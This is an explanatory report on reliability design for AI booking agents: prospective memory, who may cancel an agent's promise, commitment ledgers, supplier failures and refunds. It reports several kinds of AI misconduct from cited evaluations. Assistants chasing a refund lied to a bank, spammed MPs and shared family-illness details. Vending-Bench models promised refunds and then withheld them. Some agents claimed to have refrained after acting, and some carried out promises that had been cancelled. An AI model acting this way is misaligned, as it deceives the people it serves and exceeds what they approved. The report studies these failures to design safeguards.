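More reminders didn't help overall. When agents got automatic reminders every 30 minutes, they noticed more of the events they had to check for, but took 489 wrong actions in total, compared with 199 without reminders. Their average score was 57.8%, slightly below the 60.0% for agents with no help.

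Agents did worst on the tasks most like waiting for a hotel's answer. When an agent had to check a source other than the clock, such as email, no setup caught more than 16.7% of the tasks on average. No setup exceeded 50% on tasks carried over from an earlier day or on tasks the user had since changed. The week contained only seven tasks of the first kind, so small differences between setups mean little.

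Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, did better with a system that keeps a list of what the agent still intends to do and separately decides whether the latest event calls for action. If a user wants slides sent out after approval, for example, a discussion of revisions is related to the request but isn't a reason to send them. With this system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76% on PM-Bench, up from 52% without any added memory, and false alarms fell by more than half. The model still missed about a quarter of the tasks that were due.

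Sometimes an agent needs to update the user without being asked. Suppose the user mentions on Monday that they will arrive at their hotel after nine, and on Thursday the hotel writes that its front desk closes at eight. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would connect such facts without prompting. GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, gave the needed warning in 98% of straightforward cases, but when the user had already dealt with the problem, it correctly stayed silent only 44% of the time. GPT-4o gave only 63% of the needed warnings but stayed silent in 83% of the cases that called for it.

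Models also gave these warnings less reliably when the conversation was long or the user was asking for something else at the same time. With about 40,000 tokens of context (a token is a short piece of text) and a competing request, GPT-5.2 gave 78% of the needed warnings. Frontier models still answered direct questions about the same facts almost perfectly at up to 100,000 tokens. A model may therefore be able to say when the user is arriving if asked, but fail to mention it when the hotel's message comes in.

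These results favour letting ordinary software handle the timing, so that the model doesn't have to track when to check. A program can calculate 15:50, wake the agent then, and wake it again if the hotel emails. The model still has to judge whether the news matters.

### Who may call off a promise

The duty to report ends if the user no longer wants the booking, but the agent may hear this from someone else. Suppose the user's friend writes "Don't bother with the hotel" in a group chat that includes the agent. Under the rule that Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) apply in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, only the person to whom the agent made the promise can release the agent from it, unless that person or the operator's policy has authorised someone else. Without that authorisation, neither the friend nor even the user's boss can cancel the user's room.

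The rule also covers less direct messages. If the friend says that the user wants to cancel, the agent should ask the user. If the friend says that the hotel has closed for repairs, the agent should check whether it has, because anyone can supply a fact. If the user cancels and the friend then says "go ahead after all", the agent should leave the booking cancelled.

Wei and colleagues tested this in 1,440 scripted episodes set in a company's shared chat. An agent promised one employee to do something once a condition held, such as booking a meeting room when the agenda was final. In most episodes, someone then tried to cancel the request. The agents made two opposite errors:

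- **Override** means carrying out a promise after the creditor has released it. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, did this in 69% of runs after the creditor had directly cancelled. It typically acknowledged the cancellation and then booked the room anyway a few turns later.
- **Unauthorised release** means dropping a promise because someone without authority said to. The larger Qwen3.8-27B did this in 89% of runs after a colleague's direct cancellation, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%.

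A policy paragraph stating the creditor rule largely corrected the larger models' unauthorised releases. It did little to stop override, or carrying out promises that had been released, in the smaller models, which had failed to track whether the promise still stood. Reminding a model whom it owed could make override worse. When given a note that still listed an open commitment to the creditor, Gemma 4 12B carried out 74% of released promises, up from 53%.

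The researchers then gave five models a commitment ledger, a list that the agent updated and saw after every message. Each entry recorded whom the agent owed, what it had promised, the status, who had changed the status and a note. The ledger cut the override rate from 67% to 6% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 53% to 4% for Gemma. But without the policy, in 42% to 85% of runs, agents recorded cancellations as genuine when they came from people with no authority, and then acted on those records.

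The table gives the share of episodes that each model handled correctly. Correct handling included telling the creditor when someone they had authorised cancelled the request.

| Model | Neither | Policy only | Ledger only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 49% | 43% | 83% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35% | 63% | 39% | 73% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 36% | 59% | 35% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 44% | 33% | 48% |
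| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 35% | 27% | 40% |

Every model did best with both, but only Luna's gain over the policy alone was large enough to rule out chance. GPT-6.1 Sol wasn't in this part of the study because it never carried out a released promise. With the policy alone, it handled 81% of episodes correctly.

### A ledger for the weekend trip

A travel agent's ledger needs more fields than the one that Wei and colleagues tested, because a supplier also has to act and the user's options expire. At 15:45, the entry for the hotel might look like this:

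| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owed to | The user |
| Promise | Try to book Harbour Hotel for Friday and Saturday night, and report the result |
| Status of the promise | Open |
| Who may release it | The user, or anyone the user names |
| Last change, and by whom | The user approved the order at 14:00 |
| Status of the order | Requested |
| Evidence | Hotel's acknowledgement at 14:05; lookup at 15:45 showed "pending" |
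| Supplier's deadline | 18:00 |
| Next update due | 15:50, because the Station Hotel's offer closes at 18:00 |
| Bookings that depend on it | The flight, which the user hasn't bought |
| Note | The user will arrive after nine |

The flight and the concert ticket would have their own entries. Ordinary software could fill in the order's status from the hotel's replies and calculate when the next update is due. It could also check who sent a cancellation before marking a promise as released. Even with the policy, Qwen3.5-9B recorded 46% of unauthorised cancellations as genuine, so a deployer shouldn't leave that check to a weak model.

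The agent's promise to the user and its order with the hotel need separate statuses because one can end without the other. If the user writes "forget the hotel", the agent no longer has to find a room, but Harbour Hotel still has the order and may accept it at 17:30. The agent has to withdraw the order and tell the user whether the hotel has agreed to cancel it. Until the hotel agrees, the user could still have to pay for the room.

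## What should an agent do once a supplier has failed?

Once a supplier has clearly refused or cancelled, an agent should first tell the user what they have lost and what they still have, because the user may be about to spend more money on the trip. It should then protect anything that is about to expire, offer alternatives and pursue any refund. If the outcome is unknown, replacing the order risks a double booking.

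### A sold-out concert and a confirmed hotel

Suppose it is 15:30 on Thursday. Harbour Hotel has confirmed the 200-euro room, which the user can cancel free until six, and the user hasn't bought the 300-euro flight. The venue now reports that Saturday's concert has sold out. The user hasn't lost any money yet, but could after six. The agent might write:

> "Saturday's concert has sold out, and I couldn't get you a ticket. The venue hasn't charged you. You still have a room at Harbour Hotel for Friday and Saturday nights, and you haven't bought the flight. You could make the trip without the concert, buy a nonrefundable resale ticket for 140 euros, or cancel the hotel for free. If I don't hear from you by 17:45, I'll cancel the room."

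The agent should schedule that cancellation in the same turn. It should leave out any reason for the failure that the venue didn't give. An apology is polite, but it shouldn't obscure the deadline.

While the user decides, the agent can ask the hotel to extend free cancellation until Friday. Asking does no harm, and the deadline matters less if the hotel agrees.

If the hotel refuses and the user doesn't reply, the agent has to choose between keeping the room and cancelling it. Keeping it wastes 200 euros if the user no longer wants to go. Cancelling it costs perhaps 80 euros if the user still wants to go, because a later room would be more expensive. Keeping the room is better only if the chance that the user still wants the trip is above 71% (200 ÷ 280). The agent wouldn't have to guess if it had asked at the start, "Would you still go without the concert?" If the user has already bought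 the flight, they are more likely to travel anyway, which favours keeping the room.

### Refund requested, agreed and received

Suppose a ticket site took the user's 80 euros before finding that it had no tickets. "Your refund is being processed" is too vague, so the agent should make three separate statements instead.

| What the agent may say | Evidence it needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
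| "I've asked the site to refund your 80 euros." | An acknowledgement of the request | The site refuses |
| "The site has agreed to refund 80 euros to your card." | A written acceptance that gives the amount and method | The site pays late or not at all |
| "The 80 euros is back on your card." | A credit on the card account, or the user's word | The user may have other costs to recover |

Many agents can't see the user's card account. Such an agent can tell the user that the site reports sending the refund on Friday, and ask them to check whether it has arrived. It should also find out whether the site collected the payment. If the bank had only approved the amount, the pending charge may disappear, and no refund will show up on the statement.

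The agent should keep the refund open in its records until the money arrives, and note any legal deadline for paying it. It should also have a point at which it stops pursuing the refund. Udinmwen reports in *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* (2026) that Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, tested assistants on a train refund after the 28-day claim period had passed. One assistant told five companies about an illness in the family to put pressure on them. Gemini lied to a bank, and Grok 4.7 spammed MPs. Like the agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list, these assistants pursued something the user wanted by means the user probably wouldn't have approved.

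The agent could sensibly limit itself to one request to the merchant and one reminder after the deadline. It could then explain the remaining choices, such as a card dispute, and let the user decide. It shouldn't share the user's health or family details without asking, even if they would help.

The agent should hand some failures to a person sooner. For example, a traveller turned away by a hotel at midnight needs somebody who can authorise another room. A person should also take over if the supplier disputes the facts, or if the next step is irreversible and outside the agent's permission. As with an unknown outcome, the agent should pass on its record of the order and the next deadline so that the user doesn't have to start again.

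### When an agent may choose a substitute

Asking before every substitution keeps the user in control, but the best replacement may sell out before they answer. The alternative is for the user to set limits in advance. For the concert, they might look like this:

| Limit | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Price | At most 100 euros, including fees | A cheap ticket with a large charge at checkout |
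| Date | Saturday evening only | A Sunday concert that needs another hotel night |
| Category | The same band | A ticket for music the user doesn't like |
| Reversibility | Ask before buying anything nonrefundable | A mistake that the agent can't undo |

Reversibility probably matters most of the four in deciding whether an agent should ask the user. Suppose another band is playing on Saturday and a ticket costs 80 euros. It would be worth 120 euros to a user who likes the band and nothing to one who doesn't. The last tickets will sell out within half an hour, and the user has a 60% chance of answering in time.

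Buying at once gains the user 40 euros of value if the concert suits them and loses 80 if it doesn't. Asking first gains the 40 euros only if the concert suits them and they answer in time. If the ticket is nonrefundable, buying at once is better only when the agent is more than 83% sure the user would want the ticket. If the user can return it for a 5-euro fee, the threshold falls to 24%.

An agent will rarely be 83% sure that the user would accept a different band, so it should ask. It could be that sure about a different hotel if the user had asked for any clean double room within a kilometre of the venue. Advance permission therefore works best for things that are interchangeable or easy to cancel. Even then, the agent should report the substitution immediately, while cancelling is still free. It also shouldn't treat permission to book the original as permission to replace it, because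 a user who asks for a ticket to a particular concert hasn't said what they would like to do instead.

### Whether agents know when to stop

Limits help only if the agent notices when it has reached one. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The agent should act in one task of each pair. The other task had a single change that made acting wrong, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or conflicting instructions, so the agent had to refuse or ask a question. An agent that always acted, or always refused, would get no pairs right.

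The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did almost as well. On average, models got 80.6% of the "act" tasks right but only 59.1% of the others. They were no more careful when a task involved changing records than when it was only a request for information, which is worrying for anyone who lets an agent buy things.

In one task that closely resembles a failed booking, a user asks the agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, but the rebooking instructions contradict each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. An agent replacing a hotel booking could make the same mistake by cancelling the old room before securing the new one.

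When the right choice was not to act, the runs ended in four ways:

- In 59.9%, the agent held back and said so.
- In 19.7%, it went ahead as if nothing were wrong.
- In 17.8%, it held back but didn't clearly refuse or ask anything.
- In 2.6%, it acted and then claimed to have refrained.

The third outcome did no direct damage in the simulation, but a traveller with a six o'clock hotel deadline could lose money while waiting for an agent that has stopped without telling them.

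When the problem came to light only during the task, 74% of the failures happened after a tool result had shown it to the agent, so a better search tool wouldn't have helped much. A deployer would do better to have ordinary software compare each purchase with the user's limits and block it if the price, date or refund terms don't match.

The percentages are probably out of date because the newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, have successors. Each model also tried each task only once. Newer models aren't always better, though. In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, they got better at acting but worse at holding back, while Claude and Gemini models improved at holding back.

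### Promises that cost money to keep

An agent pursuing a refund for the user has no financial reason to give up, but the deployer of a shop's or hotel's own agent keeps the money if the refund is never paid.

Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs, shows what models may do in that position. A model starts with $500, runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and is scored on its final bank balance, according to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* notes that the simulated customers sometimes demand refunds. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to send it. The business magazine Inc. reports that the model later listed "Refund Avoidance" as one of its strategies. Its prompt had told it to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, according to Radio Royal's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a reprint of a Sky News story.

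In real life, a false promise of a refund could do more harm than a refusal. The customer may wait for the money until the deadline for disputing the card charge has passed, instead of disputing it at once.

Later models mostly withheld refunds without promising them first. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 gave customers $8.54 across six runs in which models competed, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave them $655 and still won. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 5.5 still refused refunds, Grok 4.7 refused most of them, and GPT-6 Sol sold stock it had promised to withdraw. The highest earner, GPT-6 Astra, never lied, so a model evidently doesn't have to cheat to do well.

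Honesty may not increase an agent's earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports no deception by that model and much lower earnings. But Opus 4.8 also sent large sums to fraudulent wholesalers and often left its machine mostly empty, so its honesty may have had little to do with its low earnings.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied promise-breaking by putting nine models into six simple games, such as one where diners split a bill equally and each can order an expensive dish. The researchers told each model what it and the others had publicly announced, then let it choose its move in private. Models broke their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. When they had a chance to gain at the group's expense, they took it 38.4% of the time. In most cases, their written reasoning showed little or no sign that they had noticed they were breaking a promise.

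The 38.4% figure doesn't predict how models would handle refunds. A model that keeps a customer's $3.50 gains what the customer loses, so their combined total stays the same. This would count as a "win-win" deviation under the paper's definitions if the group's welfare were measured by total money. Models took 72.9% of the opportunities in that category, although many of those in the games harmed nobody. The models also hadn't made the promises, and they were prompted to maximise their payout.

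A follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let three models write their own announcements and play ten rounds. The rate of broken announcements ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 in one game to 98.6% for Llama 4 Maverick in another. Where the rate was highest, models had usually written the deviation in their private plans beforehand. In one game, Llama often announced that it would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left everyone better off. Claude broke all its announcements in the first round of that game but only 6% in the second, after seeing the results. A shop's agent that never hears from the same customer again may get no such feedback.

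### What a profit-seeking simulation can show

These results show that some models will break a promise when they are told to make money and face no penalty for breaking it, but they don't show how often a travel company's agent would do so.

Vending-Bench rewards only the final balance. In the competitive version, models could email their "management", but it always sent the same noncommittal reply and never intervened, according to the StrictlyVC newsletter *OpenAI admits Hugging Face hack was much bigger than previously known*. A real hotel has to deal with regulators, card disputes and angry reviews. Some models also realise that the customers aren't real. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 reasoned it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". But the same model refused to commit insurance fraud, and Andon Labs warns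 against reading too much into one evaluation.

Real businesses would be a better test, but there is little evidence from them so far. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on November 30, Andon Labs let three newer models start 15 real businesses under rules that required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 12 sales in total, far too few to show how the models treat customers who want refunds.

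The simulations are still a useful warning to a deployer that plans to judge its agent by how little it pays out. The safest response is to take the refund decision away from the model. Software can apply the refund policy, issue the payment and only then let the agent tell the customer that the refund is on its way.

### Whether the deployer should guarantee the outcome

For some bookings, it is a good idea for the deployer to guarantee the trip and pay when something goes wrong, because careful wording and a refund don't give the user the weekend away they wanted. But the cost of doing so varies greatly.

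Suppose one in 200 confirmed hotel bookings fails on the night, and a replacement room costs 150 euros more. A guarantee would cost the deployer an average of 0.75 euros per booking, which most travellers would gladly pay. If the deployer instead guarantees a concert ticket at 80 euros, the venue refuses one order in five, and a resale ticket costs 140 euros, the guarantee costs an average of 12 euros per order. Users would most want the guarantee for concerts that are likely to sell out. If three in five of those orders failed, it would cost 36 euros per order, assuming resale tickets were available.

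Averages can also understate the losses on bad weekends. A festival that leads one hotel to overbook will probably fill the others too, so the deployer would face many claims at once, when replacement rooms cost the most.

The best argument for a guarantee is that it gives the deployer a reason to be careful. A company that pays for every false confirmation will check confirmations properly and stop using unreliable hotels. But a hotel may overbook more freely if somebody else compensates its guests, so the deployer would need a way to recover the money from the hotel. The deployer might also be tempted to reject valid claims.

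Control over suppliers therefore matters. A booking platform can write compensation into its contracts and remove hotels that keep turning guests away. A tool like Muse has much less influence over the businesses it pays. European law makes package travel organisers responsible for their suppliers' failures, but those organisers choose the suppliers and set the price of the whole trip.

It seems reasonable to expect every deployer to cover its own agent's errors, such as booking the wrong Naples or reporting a pending room as confirmed, because the hotel can't prevent those. A platform that has contracts with hotels could also guarantee confirmed rooms. For a concert that may sell out in minutes, a deployer should still promise only its best efforts to get tickets.
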